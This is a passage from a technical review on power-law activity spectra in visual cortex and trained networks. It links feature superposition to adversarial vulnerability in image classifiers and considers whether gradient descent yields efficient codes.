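A code for a single angle θ shows where this bound comes from. Suppose the activity consists of sines and cosines of θ, 2θ, 3θ and so on, and that the two components at frequency j each have variance λ_j. Changing the angle by a small amount δ moves the activity by a squared distance of

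2δ² Σ j²λ_j.

High frequencies are weighted more heavily because they change faster with the angle. If λ_j falls as j^(−α), the terms of the sum are proportional to j^(2−α), and the sum stays finite only if α is greater than 3. At α = 2, every frequency adds the same amount, so a code with 1,000 frequencies is 1,000 times as sensitive, in squared distance, as a code with one. At α = 4, adding frequencies to a code with one raises its sensitivity by at most about 64%.

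With d stimulus variables, the number of sine patterns up to frequency f grows as f^d, so component k has a frequency of about k^(1/d). The terms of the sum become k^(2/d)λ_k, and the sum is finite only if the spectrum falls faster than the bound, whose exponent is 3 for one dimension, 1.5 for four and 1.25 for eight. The exponent approaches 1 for stimuli with very many dimensions, such as natural images. If the spectrum's exponent is 1 or less, even the total variance grows without limit as components are added.

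In a finite population every sum is finite, so nothing changes abruptly when a spectrum's exponent crosses the bound. The bound predicts whether sensitivity to tiny changes keeps growing as the population gets larger. Combined with efficient coding, it also predicts that a code as efficient as smoothness allows should have an exponent only just above 1 + 2/d.

### Ten thousand neurons in mouse visual cortex

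To test this, Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice, using a fluorescent signal that tracks each neuron's activity. They showed the mice each of about 2,800 natural images twice. The repeats matter because a neuron's response to the same image varies from trial to trial, and ordinary principal component analysis would count that variation as part of the code.

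Their estimator, cross-validated PCA, finds the principal components from one set of responses and projects both sets onto them. It then measures the covariance of the two projections across images. Noise that is independent between repeats averages out, leaving an estimate of the variance the images cause.

The estimated spectrum was close to a power law with an exponent of about 1, fitted over components 11 to 500. The power law persisted when the experimenters whitened the images, so the cortex wasn't simply passing on the spectrum of natural scenes. The exponent rose to about 1.5 for images restricted to eight dimensions, 1.7 for images restricted to four, and 3.5 for gratings that varied only in direction. The corresponding bounds were 1.25, 1.5 and 3.

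The restricted images provide the better evidence, because a cortex that always produced the same power law would have failed this test. All three exponents are somewhat above the bound, as smoothness requires, but a smooth code that was far from efficient would also have exponents above it. Only the closeness of the exponents to the bound supports efficiency, so the case for efficiency depends on how accurately the exponents were estimated.

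### A steeper tail

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) showed that cross-validated PCA gives biased estimates. Noise averages out of the variances but still affects which directions become the components. Suppose two neurons have independent signals with variances 4 and 1, and strong shared noise pushes both up and down together. The principal components of the noisy responses then lie close to the two diagonals. The signal has variance 2.5 along each diagonal, so the estimated spectrum is flat, with values of 2.5 and 2.5 instead of 4 and 1. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* gives the same explanation of the bias.

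Their alternative computes unbiased estimates of the averages of the variances, their squares, and their higher powers, without estimating components. It then finds the spectrum that best matches these averages. In simulations designed to resemble the mouse recordings, this method recovered the true exponent, while cross-validated PCA underestimated it.

Pospisil and Pillow then reanalysed the original seven recordings and found that no single power law fitted. The variances fell with an exponent of about 0.5 over roughly the first ten components and about 1.2 after that, whereas cross-validated PCA gave an average of 1.01 for the same data. Their method assumes a form for the spectrum, here two power laws joined together, so the sharp break at ten may partly result from that assumption. The finding that no single power law fits doesn't depend on where the break lies.

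This result raises one estimate of dimensionality and lowers another. The effective dimension is 1.68 times as high as for a 1/k spectrum, because the first ten components have more similar variances. But 357 components now explain three quarters of the variance, compared with 902 for a 1/k spectrum. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), emphasises the second comparison and describes the code as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work suggested.

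The first ten components were also much more reliable than individual neurons, with an average signal-to-noise ratio 7.7 times that of a typical neuron. Redundancy should have this effect, since each component combines many neurons that respond alike. Standard models of visual cortex often explained less than a quarter of the first component's variance, so much of the activity these neurons shared was left unexplained.

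A tail exponent of 1.2 is consistent with a smooth code, but it weakens the claim that the code is as efficient as smoothness allows. The bound equals 1.2 when stimuli have ten dimensions. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* applied a nonlinear method to the same responses and estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 150. If the images vary along that many dimensions, the bound is 1.013, and the measured variances fall faster than smoothness requires. However, the estimate depends on the image set, as it dropped to about 15 for a random subset of 32 images.

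Pospisil and Pillow suggest noise as another explanation for the shape. Suppressing weak, noisy components, as the retina does in dim light, would steepen the spectrum without any smoothness requirement. A theory that relates the spectrum to energy use still holds in a weaker form after the correction. According to *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, replacing its single power law with the broken one changes the formula for information, but information still increases as the exponents fall. However, the theory assumes a power law, so it can't explain why one exists.

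### Larger populations and human brains

If a code uses very many dimensions, recording more neurons should keep revealing more of them. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* describes a test of this by Manley, Vaziri and colleagues, who recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex at nearly the same time. Half of the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. But the number of dimensions they could detect grew with the number of neurons and showed no sign of levelling off. The additional dimensions were finely patterned, extended across the cortex and had no obvious connection with behaviour.

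This is strong evidence that small recordings underestimate the number of dimensions. It has less bearing on the smoothness bound, which relates neural responses to changes in a stimulus. Dimensions that track an unknown internal state might carry useful information, but nobody can check whether similar states produce similar activity without knowing what the states are.

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, 2025) used brain scans of people who each viewed about 10,000 natural images. The scans measure changes in blood oxygen in cubes of tissue 1.8 mm wide. Like Stringer and colleagues, they kept only variance that recurred when the same image was shown again, and they also tested their components on images not used to find them. By averaging over groups of neighbouring components, they followed the spectrum across nearly four orders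 of magnitude. It was close to a power law with an exponent of about 1.6.

This number is not directly comparable with the mouse exponents, because Gauthaman and colleagues found that different estimators gave different exponents for the same scans. Each cube in a scan also averages the activity of around 100,000 neurons, which removes fine patterns. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals* avoids the first problem by applying the same estimator to mouse neurons and human scans. It found power laws over more than a thousand dimensions in both.

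The small components in the human data contained signal as well as noise. After rotating one person's activity patterns to match another's, Gauthaman and colleagues found shared responses across about two orders of magnitude of components. Matching brains by anatomy alone revealed only about ten shared components. A frontal region outside the visual system also had a spectrum of similar shape, though its signal was about ten times weaker. A theory about the smooth coding of images doesn't explain this similarity. Gauthaman and colleagues also note that other long-tailed distributions might fit the spectra as well as a power law does.

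*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) reports an exponent close to 1 in macaque primary visual cortex. The analysis used cross-validated PCA on only 166 neurons, which Kong and colleagues caution may be too few for a stable estimate.

### Power laws without a stimulus

A power law can also arise without images, training or pressure for efficiency. In *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated linear networks with random excitatory connections and overall inhibition. Each unit also received its own random input.

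Suppose the connections multiply a pattern of activity by a factor a at each step. If a is close to 1, the pattern fades slowly and random input builds up along it, so its variance is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − a). Pachitariu and colleagues scaled the connections to make the largest a almost exactly 1. In a large network with symmetric connections, a theorem about random matrices implies that the k-th largest a is below 1 by an amount proportional to k^(2/3), so the variances fall as k^(−2/3). When the connections weren't symmetric, the exponent in simulations was about 1.25 instead of 2/3, and partly symmetric connections gave values in between.

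They compared the model with recordings from mice in complete darkness. In the cortex, the exponent was between 0.7 and 0.85, close to the value for symmetric connections. Earlier estimates of 1 to 1.2 for such activity came from a method that overestimates the exponent, whereas cross-validated PCA underestimates it. In the hippocampal area CA1, the exponent was 0.4 to 0.5, which they interpret as an efficient code with little correlation between neurons. Shuffling each CA1 neuron's activity in time barely changed the exponent. A spectrum can slope even if neurons are independent, because some vary more than others.

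| Activity | Estimator | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | Cross-validated PCA | about 1 |
| The same recordings | Averages of powers of the variances | about 0.5, then 1.2 |
| Macaque visual cortex, natural images | Cross-validated PCA | about 1 |
| Human visual cortex, natural images | Cross-decomposition of brain scans | about 1.6 |
| Mouse cortex, in darkness | Shared variance, corrected method | 0.7 to 0.85 |
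| Mouse CA1, in darkness | Shared variance, corrected method | 0.4 to 0.5 |

Random connections make an exponent near 1 unremarkable by itself, but they don't explain why the exponent rose to about 3.5 when images varied along a single dimension, since the wiring was the same for every set of images. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* found that the spectrum of whole-brain activity in larval zebrafish was also roughly a power law. The spectrum kept its shape in random subsets of the neurons, which conventional models of such spectra don't reproduce.

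### Spectra and robustness in trained networks

Researchers can test the link between spectra and smoothness in artificial networks by changing the network. Image classifiers often fail on adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice but chosen to make the network give the wrong answer. If a code's spectrum falls too slowly, small changes to the input can have large effects, so networks that resist adversarial examples should have steeper spectra.

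Kong and colleagues compared ordinary versions of two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, with versions trained on adversarial examples. They measured each layer's response to 2,816 photographs and fitted a power law to components 10 to 999 of the activity spectrum. The robust networks had larger exponents throughout, as predicted. But their exponents were still well below 1, and some small perturbations fooled the networks.

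Across 40 networks, the exponent correlated only weakly with accuracy on adversarial images (0.36), accounting for about 13% of the variance. Even this correlation depended on the method for choosing which layer to compare. Robustness correlated much more strongly with how well a network predicted the responses of macaque neurons (0.77).

The theory gives some reasons to expect only a loose connection between the spectrum and robustness to attack. The spectrum describes variation across typical photographs, but an attacker searches for the worst possible change, which may be unlike any variation found among photographs. The exponent also doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every activation doubles the response to a perturbation but leaves α unchanged. Finally, a large change in a layer's activity is harmless if later layers are insensitive to it.

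Adversarial training also changes what the network represents. In the ordinary networks, a large share of units responded best to very fine patterns, unlike neurons in macaque visual cortex. The robust networks had fewer such units. Fine patterns contribute mainly to the small components, so discarding them would steepen the spectrum. It would also remove detail that an attacker could exploit. The steeper spectrum may therefore be a side effect of the change that makes the network robust.

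Kong and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nassar and colleagues (2020) changed the spectrum directly, by adding a training penalty for any departure from an exponent of 1. The penalty made small convolutional networks more resistant to adversarial attacks. This is the most direct evidence that the spectrum affects robustness, although the networks only had to recognise handwritten digits. Smoothness also justifies only part of the penalty, because the bound doesn't require flattening a spectrum that already falls faster than 1/k.

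Elmoznino and Bonner compared many trained image networks and found that those with a higher effective dimension better predicted responses in visual cortex. Kong and colleagues' robust networks also predicted cortex better, even though their spectra were steeper. Both results can hold because effective dimension depends mostly on the largest components, while the exponent describes how the smaller ones fall off. Pospisil and Pillow found that mouse visual cortex has both a higher effective dimension and a steeper tail than a 1/k spectrum. Kong and colleagues' comparison also differs from Elmoznino and Bonner's because adversarial training affects which features a network uses as well as how many dimensions they occupy.

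### How dropout changes the spectrum

Dropout adds noise inside the network, so efficient coding predicts that it will make the code more redundant. If a layer kept three identical copies of each signal, and the signals were independent and equally strong, a third of the layer's components would have three times the variance of a single signal and the rest would have none, so the spectrum would be a step. Marshall and Kirchner looked for this kind of change in an image autoencoder based on ResNet-18.

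In Marshall and Kirchner's first analysis, the exponent was slightly above 1 in the early layers, fell below 1 in the middle of the network and rose above 1 again near the end. They then trained versions of the network with dropout rates of up to 80%. More dropout generally produced steeper spectra, and a rate of 20% already gave exponents close to 1. In the middle and later layers, the spectra of the network with more dropout also looked more like a step, which they interpret as a sign of error correction. The early layers still followed a simple power law. Images are already highly redundant, so the early layers may need to add less redundancy.

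The direction of the effect agrees with efficient coding, but redundancy isn't the only way to steepen a spectrum. As noise increases, the best linear code also stops representing weak components, which loses information that adding copies would preserve. Marshall and Kirchner found that random projections of the activity explained more of the input's variance when dropout was higher. A code that kept only the coarsest components might produce the same result, because they account for most of an image's variance. Measuring how well each network preserves the weak components would distinguish the two explanations.

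The exponents are rough. Marshall and Kirchner fitted only components 10 to 50, less than one order of magnitude, and a step isn't a power law. The paper is also inconsistent about the baseline. It describes the autoencoder in its first analysis as trained without dropout, but its methods give a dropout rate of 20%.

They tested smoothness by showing the autoencoder a moving dot and following random projections of its activity. The projections were jagged in layers with an exponent below 1 and smoother in layers with an exponent above 1. This trend fits the theory, but the threshold of 1 doesn't follow from it, because the exponents were measured from responses to photographs. The dot's position along a fixed path is a single variable, for which the bound is 3. A proper test would measure the spectrum of the responses to the dot.

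The same analysis of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, gave exponents below 1 at every depth. If the pattern extended to very wide layers, small differences between texts could cause large differences in activity. This might suit language, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Text doesn't vary continuously as an angle does, so it is less clear what smoothness should mean or which value of d to use in the bound.

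### Spectra that come from the input

A network's activity spectrum can come from its data. In natural images, the power at spatial frequency f falls roughly as 1/f². An image has two spatial dimensions, so the number of components up to frequency f grows as f². Component k therefore has a frequency proportional to √k and a variance proportional to 1/k. An untrained layer that copied the pixels or applied a random rotation to the pixel vector would have an exponent of about 1.

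Marshall and Kirchner note that the early layers of their autoencoder match the spectrum of natural images, so those layers could plausibly be inheriting their spectrum from the input. Stringer and colleagues ruled out inheritance in mouse cortex by whitening the images. The same control would work for artificial networks. Whitening the inputs should flatten a layer's spectrum if the layer only inherits it, but should leave much of the slope if the layer shapes its own spectrum. An untrained copy of the network would be a second control, since its spectrum reflects only the architecture and the data.

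### Why a spectrum can't detect superposition

Even an accurate spectrum doesn't determine the number of features. In two neurons, five features arranged in a pentagon have as flat a spectrum as two features at right angles. Likewise, if 1,000 independent features of variance 1 reach the Welch bound in a layer of width 100, they spread their variance equally over the dimensions, so their spectrum is identical to that of 100 independent features of variance 10 at right angles.

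The spectrum also can't show whether individual neurons are polysemantic, since rotating all the feature directions together leaves it unchanged. The code with 1,000 features and the code with 100 differ in the shape of their activity distributions. If the 1,000 features are sparse, the activity concentrates around particular directions, which variances alone can't reveal. Sparse autoencoders use this structure by searching for directions that are rarely active instead of directions with high variance.

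## How robust are superposed codes to attack?

Superposition works because features with overlapping directions are rarely active together. Efficient coding minimises average error, which weights each combination of features by how often it occurs. An attacker can choose the combination, so a code with a very low average error may still fail badly when the attacker makes a small change to its input.

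### How far a small change can move a reading

Suppose an attacker adds an amount δ_j to each feature value x_j, and the total size of the change, √(Σ δ_j²), is at most ε. The linear reading of feature i then shifts by

Σ_j (w_i · w_j) δ_j.

The shift is largest when the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with w_i, and it then equals ε√(Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²). For directions of length one, the sum under the root is 1/D_i, where D_i is the feature dimensionality. The largest possible shift is therefore

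ε/√D_i.

A random change of the same size spreads over all n features, and its effects partly cancel. It typically shifts the reading by ε/√(nD_i), which is smaller by a factor of √n.

Part of the shift an attacker causes is correct, because changing x_i should change the reading of feature i. If the attacker leaves x_i unchanged, the largest shift is ε√(1/D_i − 1), and all of it is interference.

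| Arrangement | D_i | Largest shift | Largest shift if x_i stays the same | Typical shift from a random change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own dimension | 1 | ε | 0 | ε/√n |
| Antipodal pair | 1/2 | 1.41ε | ε | 1.41ε/√n |
| Pentagon | 2/5 | 1.58ε | 1.22ε | 1.58ε/√n |

These differences are modest, but they grow as a layer stores more features. If n features share m dimensions equally, D_i is m/n. The largest shift an attacker can cause in a reading is then ε√(n/m), which grows with n, while the typical shift from a random change is ε/√m, which doesn't depend on n.

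In the earlier example, a million features share 1,600 dimensions, and ten of them are active at strength 1. An attack one tenth the size of the input has ε = 0.32 and can shift a reading by 7.9, far past the threshold of 0.5 that separates present from absent features. The attack changes a typical feature by only about 0.0003. A random change of the same total size would shift the reading by about 0.008.

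The damage comes from many small changes adding up in the activation vector. If the attacker could change only the activation vector, by a total of ε, a reading could not shift by more than ε, however much the features overlap. The bound also assumes that the attacker can adjust every feature separately, which may not be possible by changing pixels or words.

A ReLU can't enlarge a shift, so the bound still holds after it, and sometimes the ReLU blocks an attack. When one member of an antipodal pair has the value 1, the other's input to the ReLU is −1, and a small attack can't raise it above zero. The negative bias also gives absent features some protection, but training sets it to suit ordinary interference. In the pentagon, a bias that just cancels the interference from one fully active feature leaves its two neighbours exactly at the threshold, so any further increase produces a nonzero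 output. A bias that removes errors on typical inputs can also increase the worst-case error, because the network has to lengthen its feature vectors to compensate. The bound for vectors of length |w_i| is ε|w_i|²/√D_i, which in this case rises from 1.58ε to 2.29ε.

### Attacks on the toy models

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models by changing inputs by up to a tenth of the average input size. Attacks that followed the gradient of the loss worked poorly on very sparse inputs, because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time and a ReLU at zero has no gradient. They therefore used the overlaps to calculate the best attack on each feature, then chose the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

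The bound predicts this pattern if damage is measured as squared error, since the square of the largest shift is ε²/D_i. But because the attack was computed from the overlaps, the result is close to what the algebra guarantees. The experiment mainly shows that the ReLU and bias of a trained network don't prevent this pattern.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) repeated the test with a more standard attack, which adds a little noise to get past the zero gradients and then takes one step along the gradient. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying p, the probability that a feature is active, from 1 to 0.1. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a marked dip where the features formed antipodal pairs.

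They leave the dip unexplained, but the ReLU may be part of the reason. When no feature is active and the network has no bias, an attack of size ε can cause a total squared error of ε² if each feature has its own dimension, 2ε² with antipodal pairs, and 3.27ε² with pentagons. Antipodal pairs store twice as many features per dimension, so the error per stored feature is the same as with separate dimensions. Pentagons store only 2.5 times as many, so the error per stored feature is higher. Antipodal pairs are therefore an unusually safe way to share dimensions.

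### Do overlaps predict the attack?

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied a classification task in which each input contained evidence for n classes and the correct class was the one with the most evidence. A linear network passed the input through m dimensions and then scored the classes. An attack succeeded only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

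To make class b outscore class a, the best attack changes the evidence for every class c in proportion to w_c · (w_b − w_a). It therefore also changes the evidence for classes other than a and b if their directions overlap with w_b − w_a. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps that increase the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual attacks was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions.

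This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted direction is exactly the gradient of the difference between the two scores. A gradient attack should therefore find it whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. An attack that used only the network's scores had a similarity of 0.55 for 90 classes.

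Varying the amount of superposition was a better test. When the width equalled the number of classes, the network gave each class its own dimension, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table gives accuracy under attacks of size 0.2.

| Width | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

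With one class per dimension, accuracy is below 100%, presumably because of ordinary mistakes and attacks that changed the correct answer. Adding classes could itself make the task more fragile, since the runner-up tends to be closer to the winner. But ten classes in five dimensions withstood attack better than four classes in two, so the number of classes alone can't explain the decline.

The overlaps also explain when an attack on one network works on another. If two networks' directions differ only by a rotation, the networks have the same overlaps and the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the arrangement of directions depended on the data, then compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data. With independent inputs, networks arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% did. When the correlations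 placed all the classes in a cycle, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers trained to classify images. For each attack, they measured how strongly the pixel changes pushed towards each class, leaving out the original and target classes, and correlated this with the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

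Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because with only two dimensions, moving the activation vector changes all ten class scores together, in proportions that the class directions determine.

The networks' accuracy under attack is a more serious problem for the theory. On CIFAR-10 it was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, although accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. The share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Widening the layer removed most of the interference between classes but made the network no more robust. Stevinson and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with width, so the vulnerability isn't just a general lack of capacity. That is a fair inference, but the result also suggests that overlap in the last layer influences the form of an attack without determining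 whether it succeeds, since the attacker can exploit weaknesses in earlier layers instead. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### What adversarial training removes

If overlap causes vulnerability, training a network on attacked inputs should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that it did, but they needed attacks 80% as large as the input to eliminate superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained toy models on equal parts clean and attacked inputs, with attacks a tenth the size of the input. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the one trained on attacks had half as much interference on average.

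In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features adversarially trained networks drop. The inputs had 30 strong features, scaled up by a factor of 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled down to a fifth. The networks had a width of 20. At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while the ordinary network kept all 100 at the two sparsest levels.

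Elimadi connects the weak features with the "non-robust" features of an earlier theory, in which image classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to disrupt. Another, simpler explanation is that the attacks were much larger than the weak features. By the stated settings, the attacks had a size of about 0.9 at the sparsest level, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could overwrite it completely. Even random noise of that total size would have a standard deviation of 0.09 in each feature, compared with about 0.06 for the weak features. A code that minimises average error under such noise might well drop them too, just as a linear code drops components that noise dominates. Training a third network on random noise of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on having an attacker.

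Gorton and Lewis studied a larger network, ResNet-18, using versions that others had trained against attacks of different sizes. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations and found that, with the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. They interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other change that could cause it. But a steeper activity spectrum could also lower the error. Kong and colleagues found that robust classifiers have steeper spectra, and activity that lies mostly along a few dimensions is easier to reconstruct from a few directions, however many features the network stores.

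Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activate more autoencoder features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack, though only to 128 under a one-step attack. Interference should cause such an increase, but unusual inputs of any kind might have a similar effect.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got a different answer. They fit a sparse autoencoder to a layer and add up how strongly each of its features is active over many inputs. If q_i is feature i's share of the total, the number of effective features is

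F = e^H, where H = −Σ q_i ln q_i.

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The degree of superposition is F/m, and a value above 1 means there are more effective features than neurons.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons. The counts they estimated from the activations correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights. On a small logic task, the count stopped growing as they enlarged the autoencoder if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept growing, because the autoencoder split single features into several. They therefore recommend comparing counts only between networks analysed in the same way. On the same task, dropout reduced the count by up to half, as expected if redundancy uses up width.

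The main experiments trained classifiers against attacks of increasing strength. With two classes, the number of effective features as much as doubled. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the late layers. The gain disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

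According to Bereska and colleagues, networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attack, and networks without it discard features. The pattern has exceptions. With three classes, mild adversarial training raised the number of features and strong training lowered it, and some networks had fewer features for two classes than for three. The overall trend for ResNet-18 also depends on how the layers are averaged, because layers with more parameters, mostly the late ones, get more weight.

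### Are the two sides measuring the same thing?

Gorton and Lewis add up the squared lengths of the feature vectors in the toy models and use an autoencoder's reconstruction error in ResNet-18. Bereska and colleagues measure how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's features. None of these three quantities measures the overlaps that appear in the bound.

The number of features and robustness can rise together. Suppose a network reads a property from one feature with its own dimension. An attack of size ε can shift the reading by ε. Now suppose four features normally have the same value, and the network gives each its own dimension and averages them. The same attack can shift the average by only ε/2, because the attacker has to divide the change among the four features. The number of effective features has risen from one to four, so in a layer of width 4, F/m has risen from 1/4 to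 1 without any overlap.

Sparse autoencoders can also split one quantity across several features. For example, they split a language model's representation of the character count into ten features. Adversarial training might change how many features they use for each quantity, which would change F even if the network represented the same quantities.

Knowing the exact dimensionality of every feature wouldn't be enough to determine how robust a network is. Stevinson and colleagues compare two arrangements of three classes in a plane. Classes 1 and 2 are at right angles in both. Class 3 lies halfway between them in the first arrangement, and halfway between class 1 and the direction opposite class 2 in the second. Each class has the same dimensionality, D_i, in both arrangements. But an attack of size ε can shift the difference between the scores of classes 1 and 2 by 1.41ε in the first and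 2ε in the second, because in the second the evidence for class 3 affects their scores in opposite directions. This fits another finding by Gorton and Lewis, that networks with the same number of features per dimension can differ in robustness.

The two sets of results may be compatible. The toy models had five times as many features as dimensions, and Bereska and colleagues also expect networks to discard features in that regime. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much harder task than the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Applying both measures to the same networks would test whether the results are compatible. Bereska and colleagues have refuted the claim that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. But they didn't measure the overlaps or change them independently of the training, so their results don't show that overlap is harmless.

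### What follows from efficient coding

Feature dimensionalities in a layer with m dimensions add up to at most m, so if the layer stores n features, at least one has D_i ≤ m/n. If the feature vectors have length one, an attack of size ε can shift the linear reading of that feature by at least ε√(n/m). Efficient coding theory therefore predicts this sensitivity wherever it predicts superposition. More training data of the same kind won't remove it, because feature vectors still overlap in the best code for sparse inputs. Whether an attacker can use it to change the network's final answer depends on the later layers.

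It also follows that attacks transfer between independently trained networks, if we further assume that the data determine how the features are arranged. If many arrangements are equally efficient, these networks can end up with different weaknesses.

For noisy codes, efficient coding theory predicts an amount of redundancy suited to random errors. An attack of the same size can do √n times as much harm, so this redundancy may be far too little against an attacker. A loss that measures only the worst-represented component doesn't solve this problem, because it still averages over random noise.

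To resist attack, a code needs a different objective, which is to minimise the error after an attacker has chosen the most harmful change to each input. Gorton and Lewis describe adversarial training in roughly this way, as minimising the greatest interference instead of the average. Under this objective, the best code may drop weak features when the layer is full and add redundant ones when it has room. The number of features can therefore rise or fall. A firmer prediction is that an attack of a given size will shift the readings that matter to the task by less.

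## Could training produce these codes without pressure for efficiency?

Efficient coding theory explains a code by the limits it operates under, but most trained networks have few obvious limits. They run almost without noise, their loss rarely penalizes activity, and they store activations with high precision. Some of their layers are wider than their input. If such networks still have codes that look efficient, something else in training may be the cause.

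### What could take the place of noise and energy

One reply is that ordinary training contains limits that work like noise or cost. The clearest case is weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights. Suppose a linear network W has to reconstruct an input x after noise of variance σ² corrupts each coordinate. Its expected loss is

E|x − W(x + noise)|² = E|x − Wx|² + σ²‖W‖².

The noise adds the same term as weight decay. With either, the best network multiplies a component of variance λ by λ/(λ + σ²), so it keeps strong components and suppresses weak ones.

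Finite data creates a similar threshold. Suppose a component accounts for variance s in the correct answers, and the training labels contain noise of variance v. Ignoring the component adds s to the squared error. Estimating its weight from N examples adds about v/N, because the estimate is imprecise. The component is worth using only if s > v/N, so either more data or less noise lowers the threshold.

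Interference also adds error to each reading, as noise does, and normalisation layers act as a power budget by keeping each activation vector at a roughly fixed length. Without such a budget, a network can reduce the effect of noise by making its activations larger. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, injected noise only into the deeper layers of some networks. The weights and biases before that point became very large, so the noise had little effect.

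These limits are the right kind, but they may be too weak. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with a standard weight decay of 0.0001. In the linear example, a penalty of that size halves a component with variance 0.0001 but shrinks one with variance 1 by only 0.01%. It is therefore unlikely to explain a strong preference among features that are all fairly common.

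### Gradient descent learns common features first

Benjamin and colleagues found such preferences in three kinds of network trained to classify photographs. They measured how much each layer's activity changed when a striped pattern rotated slightly. All three kinds were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in photographs, as people are. Untrained networks did not show this pattern. After training on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, networks became more sensitive to diagonals but kept part of their old preference, which comes from the architecture.

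Colour gave a cleaner test because the grid of pixels doesn't favour any hue. The networks' sensitivity to each hue followed how often it appeared in the training images. When the experimenters shifted every hue by 90 degrees and retrained a network, its sensitivity shifted too.

Efficient coding predicts this if capacity is scarce, but these networks are noiseless when tested and have layers with more units than the input has pixels. Benjamin and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to the order in which gradient descent learns. They analyse a linear network that multiplies its input by N weight matrices in turn and learns to reproduce that input. If the weights start small and line up with the principal components, the network's overall gain on component i grows at the rate

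dg_i/dt = N λ_i g_i^(2−2/N) (1 − g_i),

where λ_i is the component's variance. Every gain eventually reaches 1, so a fully trained network has no preference. Until then, components with more variance are ahead. With two or more matrices, growth also depends on the current gain, so a weak component stays near zero while a strong one rises steeply.

The table compares the efficient code for a noisy layer with linear networks trained until the first gain reaches 0.99, using the earlier signal with component variances of 16, 4 and 1. The gain on each component starts at 0 in networks with one matrix and at 0.01 in networks with two.

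| Component variance | Efficient code (noise variance 1, total power 11) | One matrix, stopped early | Two matrices, stopped early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The ranking is the same in every column, so we can't identify the cause from the output's sensitivities alone. We could identify it by training for longer, which brings the gains of the linear networks closer to 1 but leaves the gains unequal in a code limited by noise and power.

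The hidden layer offers another test. The efficient encoder partly whitens the signal, so its own gains on the three components are 0.66, 0.87 and 1, the reverse of the order at the output. In the two-matrix network, if the matrices share the gain equally, the gains at the hidden layer are 0.99, 0.30 and 0.13. (This difference concerns the components of a signal. For the values of a single variable, such as hue, efficient coding also predicts that hidden layers are more sensitive to common values.)

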